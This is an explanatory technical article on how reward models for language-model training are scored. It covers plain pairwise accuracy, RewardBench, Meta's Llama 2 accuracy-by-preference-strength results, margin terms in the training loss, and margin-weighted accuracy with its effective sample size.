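# Scoring reward models: plain, weighted and hard-example accuracy

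## What does plain pairwise accuracy measure?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score, that estimates how good the answer is. Developers of language models use these scores in place of human judgement, which is too expensive to collect for every answer produced in training. Most reward models are built from language models. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which the developer takes an existing language model and adds a linear layer that converts its internal representation at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or part of one) into the score.

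Developers then train the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one labelled better (the chosen answer) and one labelled worse (the rejected answer). The label can come from a person, another language model acting as a judge, or an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly.

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, describe it as a procedure in two steps. Developers assume that the preferences in their data reflect some true measure of quality, the ground-truth reward, which they cannot observe directly, and they fit a reward model $r$ to the preference data as a substitute. They then train a second language model, called the policy. The policy generates answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them,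 and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that its average score rises. A penalty on the distance between the policy and its starting point keeps it from drifting too far. In symbols, the training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer drawn from the policy $\pi$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the policy before training, KL a standard measure of how far two probability distributions lie apart, and $\lambda$ the strength of the penalty.

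Best-of-N is simpler and leaves the policy unchanged. The policy generates N answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one.

A bad reward model spoils either procedure, and finding this out through an RLHF run is expensive. Developers therefore want to test the reward model alone. They usually run it on preference pairs that were not in its training data and count how often it scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.

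### The Bradley-Terry model

The test closely mirrors the way in which reward models learn. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a statistical model of paired comparisons in 1952, and it remains the default basis for training reward models. It turns two scores into a probability that the first answer is the preferred one:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

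Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5. A difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change any probability. A single score of 2.1 therefore has no meaning in isolation, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading it as the probability that an answer is correct.

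Training looks for the parameters that make the labels in the data most probable. With $y_c$ for the chosen and $y_r$ for the rejected answer, the loss to be minimized is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this loss as logistic regression on score differences. For a single pair, the loss is 0.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, 0.69 when the scores are equal, and 3.05 when the chosen answer scores 3 points lower. The loss thus depends on both the order of the scores and the gap between them.

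### Counting the correct pairs

Plain accuracy keeps only the order. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, count a pair as a win if the chosen answer gets the higher score, and report the percentage of wins. For $n$ pairs,

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_{c,i}) > r(x_i,y_{r,i})\,\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Razin and colleagues write the same idea in terms of the ground-truth reward: accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model and the ground-truth reward put in the same order.

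Here is the calculation for five pairs with invented scores. The score gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

| Pair | Score of chosen answer | Score of rejected answer | Score gap | Counts as | Bradley-Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 0.4 | +1.7 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.1 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −1.4 | 0 | 1.62 |
| 4 | −1.2 | −3.0 | +1.8 | 1 | 0.15 |
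| 5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.74 |

Three of the five gaps are positive, so the accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. Pair 4 counts as correct although both scores are negative, because only the comparison within the pair matters. The last column, included for contrast, averages 0.67, barely better than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every answer the same score. Pair 3 accounts for almost half of that column's total, but it counts the same toward accuracy as pair 5, which the model got wrong by a tenth of a point.

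### Why this measure became the standard

Plain accuracy is relatively easy to measure. It requires only a label for each pair, without ratings, access to the ground-truth reward or a trained policy. Lambert and colleagues estimated that rerunning their whole test for 75 models would take about 1,000 hours on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor, or roughly 13 hours per model.

Plain accuracy is also easy to interpret, because random guessing averages 50%. The fewer pairs a test set has, the further above 50% a score must be to distinguish it from chance. The standard deviation of a score from random guessing is about 0.9 percentage points on 2,985 pairs but more than 9 points on 28 pairs, so a score of 60% on a very small test set is weak evidence that a model does better than guessing.

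Accuracy can also compare models whose scores lie on different scales. This mattered in practice because of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. A policy trained with DPO can still serve as a reward model. Its score for an answer comes from the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the policy before training. Lambert and colleagues found that DPO models produced large negative scores, since the calculation adds up log probabilities over all the tokens of an answer, while the scores of reward models with a linear output layer had distributions with many different ranges and shapes. Averages of the raw scores would be useless for comparing these models. Accuracy can be used to compare them all because it depends only on the order of the scores within each pair, which stays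 the same under any change of scale that keeps larger scores larger.

RewardBench established the practice. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it on 20 March 2024, and the launch post, *RewardBench* (2024), presented it as the first benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. Frick, Li and colleagues, who built a competing benchmark later that year, agreed in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) that it was the only earlier one for RLHF. Before RewardBench, developers had mostly tested reward models on held-out data from older RLHF projects, such as Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues or OpenAI's summarization data. According to Lambert and colleagues, accuracy on those sets peaks at 60 to 70% because the annotators disagreed with one another.

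RewardBench tried to avoid the problem by using pairs in which one answer is better for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a factual error in the other answer. Its core set has 2,985 pairs in four sections: Chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456, selected or written to be difficult), Safety (740) and Reasoning (1,431). Ai2 started with over 30 models, and the paper covers more than 80. The best open model in the paper's ranking, ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, had a total score of 89.0.

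That total is not quite a plain accuracy, because it gives some pairs more weight than others. Lambert and colleagues calculate a score for each section and then average the section scores, with a fifth section of older test sets at half weight. The four core sections count equally despite their different sizes, so on average one Chat pair moves the total about four times as far as one Reasoning pair. Within Reasoning, they also give the mathematics pairs extra weight so that mathematics and code count equally. These weights depend on a pair's category, not on its two answers.

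*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) still measures accuracy, but it replaces most of the original pairs with sets of one correct and three incorrect answers, where the reward model must score the correct answer highest. Guessing then yields 25% instead of 50%, which leaves more room between chance and the strongest models. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version, RewardBench. Researchers still report results on both benchmarks, as *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) does.

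### What the formula leaves out

Annotators often record more than which answer is better. They may rate each answer from 1 to 5, or mark a preference as slight or strong. According to Lambert's textbook, the most common practice is to reduce all this to chosen and rejected, which discards the strength of the preference. This strength is called the preference margin, and it is how much better the chosen answer is by the annotator's rating or by the ground-truth reward. If the chosen answer is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, the preference margin is 3.

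It is easy to confuse the preference margin with the score gap, since the literature calls both of them "margin". Suppose that the annotator had also rated the answers in the first three pairs of the example:

| Pair | Ratings (chosen, rejected) | Preference margin | Scores (chosen, rejected) | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 3 | 1 | 2.1, 0.4 | +1.7 |
| 2 | 5, 2 | 3 | 0.3, 0.2 | +0.1 |
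| 3 | 5, 1 | 4 | −0.5, 0.9 | −1.4 |

The annotator found the answers in pair 1 almost equally good, but the reward model gives them very different scores. In pair 2, the difference in quality is large, but the model scores the answers almost the same. Pair 3 has the largest preference margin, and the model ranks its answers in the wrong order. The preference margin is fixed for each pair, while the score gap depends on which reward model is being tested.

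Usage varies even within single papers. Lambert and colleagues write "margin" for a difference between ratings when they describe one of their data sources, and for a difference between scores when they describe the output of the models. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, define the margin as the score gap, and so do Malik and colleagues with their "reward margin". In the loss function that Meta used for its Llama 2 models, both quantities appear together:

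$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r) - m(y_c,y_r)\big).$$

The formula subtracts the preference margin $m$ from the score gap, so a low loss requires a wider gap where the annotators saw a bigger difference. For pair 2, the loss rises from 0.64 to 2.95 even though the model has the order right. Meta dropped the margin term for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank after the team scaled up the data.

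Plain accuracy ignores the preference margin and uses only the sign of the score gap. Ignoring the gap's size does no harm in best-of-N, which picks the top-scoring answer however small its lead. The size does matter in RLHF. Razin and colleagues prove that training is slow when the scores for a prompt have low variance, and they point out that this variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy. Two reward models can have the same accuracy but very different score variances.

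The formula also treats every label as certain. A pair on which nine out of ten annotators agreed counts the same as one on which six out of ten did. Unreliable labels lower the accuracy of good models as well as bad ones. If 35% of the labels in a test set contradict the ground-truth reward, a reward model that perfectly reproduces the ground-truth order will score 65%.

The formula also leaves out where the two answers came from. In one part of RewardBench, the chosen answers are from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones are from Alpaca 7B, a far weaker model, while many of the code pairs differ by only one or two tokens. During RLHF, a reward model has to tell apart answers that all come from the current policy. Razin and colleagues warn that benchmark accuracy may be misleading when the benchmark's prompts or answers differ much from those in training.

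Some variants keep the same pairs but weight them differently, so an error on one pair can lower the score more than an error on another. Other variants change which pairs are counted, usually by keeping only the difficult ones.

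## How does accuracy change with the strength of the preference?

Reward models order clear pairs correctly more often than close ones. Meta measured this difference in 2023 while developing Llama 2, a family of openly released language models. It published its reward models' accuracy for each strength of preference and tested how a change in the training loss affected accuracy in each group.

### The Llama 2 results

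*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) had annotators write a prompt, read two answers and choose one. The answers came from two variants of the model with different randomness settings, which made them more diverse. The annotator then rated the chosen answer as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/unsure". These four ratings are a coarse measure of the preference margin. Meta collected over 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and held out 1,000 from each batch for testing.

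Helpfulness and safety can conflict, so the team collected separate data for each and trained two reward models. Both models then took both tests:

| Reward model | Test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% | 63.2% |
| Safety | Helpfulness | 64.6% | 57.5% | 53.8% | 52.2% | 56.2% |
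| Safety | Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 64.5% |
| Helpfulness | Safety | 89.9% | 73.2% | 63.8% | 54.5% | 62.8% |

Accuracy falls from left to right in every row and ends a few points above chance. The best overall score on the helpfulness pairs was only 63.2%. GPT-4 scored 58.6% when asked to pick the better answer in each pair.

The two models also differ most where the preference is strongest. On the helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model leads the safety model by 7.0 points overall, but by 16.1 points in the "significantly better" group and 2.5 points in the "negligibly better" group.

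Touvron and colleagues emphasize that accuracy on the more distinct pairs "matters the most" for improving the chat model. They add that annotators agree more often on such pairs, but they report no experiment comparing policies trained with reward models that differed in accuracy on them. The claim is plausible, because a reward model that errs on a clear pair favours a much worse answer. But a policy that has already improved produces answers of similar quality, so the reward model mostly has to compare close pairs.

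### Why close pairs are harder

A reward model estimates the difference in quality between two answers with some error. Suppose it underestimates every difference by 0.6. If the true difference is 1.5, the estimate is 0.9 and the model still orders the pair correctly. If the true difference is 0.3, the estimate is −0.3 and the model reverses the order.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, turn this observation into a lower bound on accuracy. Let $\Delta^*$ be the difference between two answers in ground-truth reward, so that its absolute value is the preference margin, and let $\hat\Delta$ be the difference between the reward model's scores for the same answers. The order is correct whenever the error $|\hat\Delta - \Delta^*|$ is smaller than $|\Delta^*|$. For any threshold $k > 0$, a pair can therefore be in the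 wrong order only if its preference margin is below $k$ or the error is at least $k$. The mean squared error divided by $k^2$ limits how often an error of that size can occur. With high probability, this gives

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr\big(|\Delta^*| \ge k\big) \;-\; \frac{D \cdot C}{k^2\,\lambda},$$

where $D$ is a constant, $C$ grows with the flexibility of the reward model and shrinks with the number of training pairs, and $\lambda$ measures how well the training pairs cover the differences that matter in the test. The bound assumes that the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward model is capable of representing the ground-truth reward. It is high when many pairs have large preference margins, or when the model has seen enough suitable data to keep its errors small.

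One experiment tested the effect of the margin on synthetic data. It used 16 random vectors as both prompts and answers, and a small neural network supplied the ground-truth reward, between −1 and 1. A second version of this reward kept the order of the answers to each prompt but spaced their rewards evenly, 0.125 apart. Networks that learned from the evenly spaced version ordered more pairs correctly, but this advantage shrank as the number of training pairs grew.

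Pukdee and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 10% and 30% of pairs with the smallest margins. Even spacing had a larger advantage on these pairs than over all pairs, and with it the networks needed much less data to reach the same accuracy. This supports the theory, although the spacing also changed the training labels. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer whose reward is 0.01 higher wins 50.2% of comparisons, and one whose reward is 0.125 higher wins 53.1%. The evenly spaced reward therefore gave the closest pairs more consistent labels as well as more room for error.

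In a further experiment with real preference data, Pukdee and colleagues trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on pairs from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on SHP, a set of human preferences collected at Stanford, had the smallest average score gap (8.8) and an accuracy of 78.4%. The model trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues had a larger gap (10.8) but a lower accuracy (74.0%). The researchers attribute this to a difference in coverage, since the Anthropic data emphasizes safety while UltraFeedback contains general requests.

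Annotators are also less reliable on close pairs. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people repeat 75 judgements after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer again in 73.9% of the 46 pairs they had first rated "much better", but in only 58.6% of the 29 rated "slightly better". With so few pairs, the difference could be due to chance, although it agrees with what Meta saw among its own annotators. The researchers then dropped the "slightly better" pairs from their tests.

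Unreliable labels lower the accuracy of even a perfect reward model, so some of the decline in the Llama 2 table must come from annotators who were unsure and had to choose anyway.

### The mix of pairs in the test set

Because accuracy depends on the preference margin, a model's overall score depends on how many clear and close pairs the test set contains. If $p_g$ is the share of pairs in margin group $g$ and $a_g$ is the model's accuracy in that group, then

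$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,a_g.$$

A reward model that is right on 80% of large-margin pairs and 60% of small-margin pairs would score 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 60 = 75% on a test set with three quarters large-margin pairs. It would score 65% on a set with one quarter large-margin pairs.

The Llama 2 helpfulness model has an overall accuracy of 63.2% on the helpfulness pairs and 62.8% on the safety pairs, so it seems to do about equally well on both. But when the pairs are grouped by strength of preference, it is 9.2, 5.7 and 2.9 points more accurate on the safety pairs for the three stronger ratings, and 0.2 points less accurate for the weakest. These overall figures are possible only if the safety set contains a larger share of close pairs.

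The mix can also change over time. Touvron and colleagues report that the share of "negligibly better" pairs rose dramatically from batch to batch while the share of "significantly better" pairs fell. The answers came from successively better versions of the chat model, and annotators found it harder to choose between two good answers. Suppose the four groups, from strongest to weakest preference, made up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of an early test set and 10, 20, 30 and 40% of a late one. With the helpfulness model's accuracies from the table, the overall score would drop from 70.2% to 61.7%, even though the model's accuracy on each group stayed the same.

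### Reweighting to a common mix

The remedy is to compare scores as if both test sets had the same mix. The evaluator sorts the pairs of each set into the same margin groups, calculates the accuracy in each group, and averages these accuracies with one set of shares $w_g$ for both:

$$\text{accuracy at the common mix} = \sum_g w_g\,a_g.$$

Giving each pair the weight $w_g/p_g$ before averaging leads to the same result. Here is an invented example in which two models took different tests:

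| | Accuracy, large margin | Accuracy, small margin | Share of large-margin pairs | Plain accuracy | Accuracy at a 50:50 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 25% | 65% | 70% |
| Model B | 76% | 56% | 75% | 71% | 66% |

Model B has the higher plain accuracy, although it is 4 points worse than model A on both kinds of pair. Using the same mix of pairs for both models correctly ranks A above B. The same calculation, with equal shares for the four ratings, gives the Llama 2 helpfulness model an accuracy of about 70% on the safety pairs and 66% on the helpfulness pairs.

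The evaluator chooses $w_g$. Equal shares are simple, but shares that match the mix of clear and close pairs in policy training are more relevant if the evaluator can estimate that mix. The choice can affect a ranking when one model is better on clear pairs and another on close ones.

Reweighting works only if the groups mean the same thing in both sets. "Slightly better" on Meta's four-point scale may not match "slightly better" on a five-point scale that also allows "about the same". Giving a small group more weight also makes the result less certain. If model B's test had 1,000 pairs, plain accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and accuracy at the 50:50 mix would have one of about 1.8, because the 250 small-margin pairs would count for half the score. Reweighting does not remove differences in subject matter or the source of the answers.

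This procedure weights whole groups to make test sets comparable. Margin-weighted accuracy, by contrast, gives more weight to the pairs with larger preference margins.

### Adding a margin to the training loss

Developers can also use the strength of preference in training. As described above, Meta subtracted a preference margin $m$ from the score gap in the loss. Touvron and colleagues tried two scales. The small one set $m$ to 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four ratings, and the large one used 3, 2, 1 and 0. The accuracies of the helpfulness model on the helpfulness pairs were:

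| Margin in the loss | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 66.9% | 59.8% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| Small | 80.4% | 67.3% | 60.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| Large | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

The large margin raised accuracy by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and lowered it by 0.2 on the closest. The small margin raised accuracy in every group, but by no more than 1.3 points. The table has no error ranges, so the differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise. Overall, the small margin scores 0.1 points higher on Meta's test set, but the large one would score higher on a set with enough clear pairs.

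The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, more strongly with the large scale. Touvron and colleagues warn that this could matter in RLHF, because learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) can be sensitive to changes in the distribution of rewards.

Meta's reason for dropping the term in Llama 3 fits the synthetic experiment by Pukdee and colleagues, in which larger margins helped less as the training set grew. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta still took preference strength into account by filtering out pairs with similar answers before training.

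### Adaptive margins

Ratings require extra annotation work, and the numbers Meta assigned to them were arbitrary. Later researchers have tried to get a margin for each pair in other ways.

Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, had GPT-4 rate the strength of preference in Anthropic's dialogue data on a scale much like Meta's. Training with these margins raised accuracy on the test set from 60.8% to 61.7%. They then replaced the ratings with the average score gap of the current training batch, subtracting it only for pairs whose own gap was below that average. Accuracy rose for all five models on all six datasets. The smallest model gained 6.3 points on the Anthropic data, but the largest, with 7 billion parameters, gained only 0.2 to 0.7 points, depending on the dataset. These are overall accuracies, so they don't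 show whether the gains came from clear or close pairs.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) takes a similar approach, measuring preference strength by the average score gap from several reward models. It reports that a margin based on this gap brought only minor gains when the training data consisted of strong preferences, since those pairs already differed widely. Adding the margin to all the data was more effective.

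*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticizes the whole approach of subtracting a margin in the loss as ad hoc, because no model of how people assign ratings explains why the loss should have that form. The paper instead proposes ordinal regression, a statistical method for ordered categories that starts from such a model and learns all its parameters from the data.

In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025), Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues avoid numerical ratings because annotators use them inconsistently. Instead, an annotator compares two preference pairs and judges which preference is stronger. The score gap on the weaker pair then serves as the margin for the stronger one. They added this to DPO, in which the same model acts as policy and reward model, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback.

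They selected the comparisons in two ways. In the balanced version, every preference pair appears equally often as the stronger of the two. In the random version, they draw both pairs at random, so clear preferences take that role more often. A larger reward model judged the resulting policies against one trained with plain DPO:

| Training method | Accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
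| Plain DPO | 71.2% | – |
| Margin taken from ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% |
| Loss multiplied by the margin | 72.1% | 53.7% |
| Compared preferences, balanced | 80.0% | 57.8% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% |

The balanced version has by far the highest accuracy. It gained accuracy on pairs with small preference margins but lost accuracy on pairs with large ones, and its policy did worse than the random version's, even though the random version was 9 points less accurate. This gives some support to Meta's claim that clear pairs matter most. Chittepu and colleagues hypothesize that the balanced version overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

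The two versions trained on different selections of comparisons, so their accuracy on clear pairs may not explain why the policies differed. The judge is also imperfect, and agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 69% of 512 prompts. When the researchers started from only 7,500 preference pairs, the contrast nearly disappeared. The balanced version had an accuracy of 67% and a win rate of 68%, compared with 66% and 71% for the random version.

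## How is accuracy weighted by preference margin?

Margin-weighted accuracy counts each preference pair in proportion to its preference margin, so an error on a pair with a margin of 4 costs four times as much as an error on a pair with a margin of 1. The evaluator adds up the margins of the pairs that the reward model orders correctly and divides by the sum of all the margins. With $m_i$ for the preference margin of pair $i$,

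$$\text{margin-weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\mathbb{1}\big[\,r(x_i,y_{c,i}) > r(x_i,y_{r,i})\,\big]}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

The three rated pairs in the first section had margins of 1, 3 and 4, and the reward model ordered the first two correctly. Its plain accuracy is 2/3, or 67%, but its margin-weighted accuracy is (1 + 3)/(1 + 3 + 4), or 50%.

If all pairs have the same margin, plain and weighted accuracy are equal. Random guessing averages 50% on both. Multiplying every margin by the same number doesn't change weighted accuracy, so an evaluator can stretch ratings evenly from a 1 to 5 scale to a 0 to 100 scale without affecting the result. An uneven stretch does change the result, because it makes some margins larger relative to others.

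### Weighted accuracy as lost quality

Suppose that a reward model picks one answer from each pair, as it does in best-of-N with N = 2, and that the margins are differences in ground-truth reward. If the model orders a pair correctly, it picks the chosen answer and loses nothing. If it reverses the order, it picks the rejected answer, which is worse by $m_i$. The total loss is therefore the sum of the margins of the wrongly ordered pairs. A model that got every pair wrong would lose the sum of all the margins, so

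$$1 - \text{margin-weighted accuracy} = \frac{\text{quality lost}}{\text{most quality that could be lost}}.$$

A margin-weighted accuracy of 80% means that picking responses with the model loses 20% of the total quality difference between the paired responses. Picking at random would lose half of it. The model therefore achieves 60% of a perfect reward model's improvement over random picking. In general, this share is twice the margin-weighted accuracy minus one.

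*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) defines a similar quantity for decision rules learned from comparisons. Its normalized average regret is the average utility a learned rule loses, divided by the average difference between the best and worst options. With two options per decision, that difference is the preference margin, so normalized average regret equals one minus margin-weighted accuracy. The losses must be averaged before dividing, because dividing each loss by its own pair's margin would make every error count as 1 and give the ordinary error rate.

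A reward model can have high plain accuracy and still lose a lot of quality. If 99 pairs have a margin of 0.01 and one pair has a margin of 10, a model that errs only on the last pair has an accuracy of 99% but loses 91% of the total margin. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes the same point in its theory of best-of-N, where a low pairwise error rate does not imply a small loss of expected true reward. According to *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025), analyses of pairwise comparison often overlook how reward differences affect this loss.

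Weighted accuracy can be read as an exact measure of lost quality only when the reward model chooses between two answers, and the result applies in practice only if the test pairs resemble the answers it will have to choose between. In best-of-N sampling with more than two answers, the reward model has to pick the best of them, and the next-best answers may be only slightly worse. In RLHF, the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

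### Two models with the same plain accuracy

In an invented test set of 100 pairs, 50 have a margin of 0.1 and 50 have a margin of 1.0, so the margins add up to 55.

| | Errors at margin 0.1 | Errors at margin 1.0 | Plain accuracy | Quality lost | Margin-weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 5 | 75% | 7.0 of 55 | 87.3% |
| Model B | 5 | 20 | 75% | 20.5 of 55 | 62.7% |

Both models make 25 errors, but model B loses almost three times as much quality. If each pair were two answers drawn from the policy, best-of-two with model A would achieve 75% of the possible improvement over a random choice, and with model B only 25%.

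The difference between the two measures depends on whether a model's correct decisions fall on the pairs with large margins. If $c_i$ is 1 for a correctly ordered pair and 0 for an error, and $\bar m$ is the average margin, then

$$\text{margin-weighted accuracy} = \text{plain accuracy} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(m, c)}{\bar m}.$$

The covariance is positive when the model does better on clear pairs. In the example it adds 12.3 points for model A and subtracts 12.3 for model B. Accuracy usually rises with the preference margin, as it does for model A, so a reward model's margin-weighted accuracy will usually be higher than its plain accuracy. Comparing one model's weighted figure with another's plain figure would therefore favour the first model.

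Weighting can also reverse a ranking. *Stay on Topic, Please* (2021), a study outside reward modelling, compares models that classify readers' comments by how well they fit a news article. Its weighted accuracy penalises confusing neighbouring classes less than confusing distant ones. On data from the Wall Street Journal, a method called Doc2Vec had higher plain accuracy than a neural network called a Siamese LSTM (44.4% against 34.8%) but slightly lower weighted accuracy (76.9% against 77.6%). Reversals were the exception in that study, and the models with the highest and lowest plain accuracy generally also had the highest and lowest weighted accuracy.

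### Weighting the Llama 2 results

We can estimate the margin-weighted accuracy of real reward models from the accuracies Meta published for each strength of preference. The estimate also depends on the share of each rating in the test set, which Meta did not publish. The table below assumes that 12% of the helpfulness pairs were "significantly better", 26% "better", 33% "slightly better" and 29% "negligibly better". This mix reproduces the helpfulness model's published overall accuracy of 63.2%. For the safety model it gives 55.6% instead of the published 56.2%, so the mix is at best approximately right.

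*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar mix in a dataset from Nvidia. The annotators had no overall preference in 22% of pairs, a slight one in 33% and a stronger one in 45%.

The most obvious weights for the four ratings are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the same values as Meta's large margin in the training loss. Meta's small margin would give the same result because it is the large margin divided by three. The other rows show results for different weights.

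| Weights, strongest to weakest rating | Helpfulness model | Safety model | Difference (points) | Effective sample size per 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (plain accuracy) | 63.2% | 55.6% | 7.6 | 1,000 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 66.7% | 57.2% | 9.5 | 832 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 69.6% | 58.6% | 11.0 | 598 |
| 9, 4, 1, 0 | 72.4% | 60.1% | 12.3 | 422 |

Both models score higher with each of the weightings, and the helpfulness model's lead grows because the lead is largest on the clearest pairs. The percentages depend heavily on the weights, but the helpfulness model stays ahead on this test whatever the weights, because it is more accurate in all four groups.

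When neither model leads in every group, the ranking can depend on the weights. Meta's helpfulness model trained with the small margin in the loss was 0.1 points ahead of the large-margin version on plain accuracy. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and the same assumed mix, the large-margin version leads, 69.5% to 69.3%, though differences this small may be noise.

Margin-weighted accuracy still depends on the mix of clear and close pairs. In the previous section's example, going from the early to the late mix lowered the helpfulness model's plain accuracy by 8.5 points. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0, its weighted accuracy would fall by 5.3 points, from 74.8% to 69.5%. Evaluators therefore still need to adjust results from different test sets to a common mix before comparing them.

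### Effective sample size

The last column of the table shows the price of weighting. When a few pairs carry much of the weight, chance errors on those pairs have a large effect on the result. The usual way to express this is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same precision:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

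For 1,000 pairs with the assumed mix and weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weights add up to 1,210 and their squares to 2,450, so the effective sample size is 1,210²/2,450, or about 600. The 290 pairs with zero weight contribute nothing at all. If $a$ is the margin-weighted accuracy, its standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n_{\text{eff}}}}.$$

The uncertainty in the helpfulness model's weighted accuracy is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for its plain accuracy. Meta would have needed about 50% more pairs to make the weighted figure as precise as the plain one.

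When pairs have unequal weights, an ordinary standard error calculated from the number of pairs would be too small. *ABCDE* (2024), a method for evaluating the differences between two clusterings of the same items, also samples pairs that can have unequal weights, so it calculates confidence intervals from the standard error of the weighted mean. The paper notes that these intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human judgements. This omission is more serious for margin-weighted accuracy than for plain accuracy, because people supply both the label and the weight.

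### Where the weights come from

In experiments with a known ground-truth reward, the margins are exact. Otherwise an evaluator has to estimate them, usually from comparative ratings, separate ratings of the two answers, or another model's scores.

Comparative ratings such as "slightly better" are the most direct source of preference margins, but they are ordinal, meaning they have an order without fixed distances. "Significantly better" may correspond to three times the difference of "slightly better", or to ten times. *Beyond Binary Preferences* raises the same problem for training losses, where it is unclear whether a strong preference should count twice or three times as much as a weak one. Its ordinal regression learns thresholds on the score gap, so that a gap between the first two thresholds predicts "slightly better", a gap between the next two "better", and so on. When the researchers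 moved all the training labels by one level, average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels, because the thresholds adjusted to the shift. Fixed weights can't adjust in this way, but learned thresholds depend on the scores of the model that learned them, so they can't simply replace the weights in a test of other models.

Annotators also disagree about how strong a preference is. HelpSteer2-Preference collected three to five judgements for most pairs on a six-step scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". Agreement on direction and strength was only moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.489 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Wang, Bukharin and colleagues then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped pairs where those three differed by more than two steps. This raised kappa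 to 0.843, as discarding disagreement was bound to do. A weight based on one person's judgement will be considerably less reliable than one based on several. Errors in the weights mostly average out over a large test set if they are unrelated to the reward model's errors.

The second source is a separate rating for each answer. The evaluator subtracts the rejected answer's rating from the chosen one's, so this works even for answers that annotators never compared side by side. HelpSteer2-Preference had annotators rate each answer for helpfulness on a five-point scale and then compare the two. The rating differences correlated strongly with the comparative judgements (Pearson's R = 0.90). But in 45.5% of the pairs with equal ratings, the annotators still consistently preferred one answer. Weighting by rating difference would give all of these pairs zero weight, which removes them from the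 test. In 7.4% of the samples, the annotators had no overall preference even though the ratings differed by at least one point.

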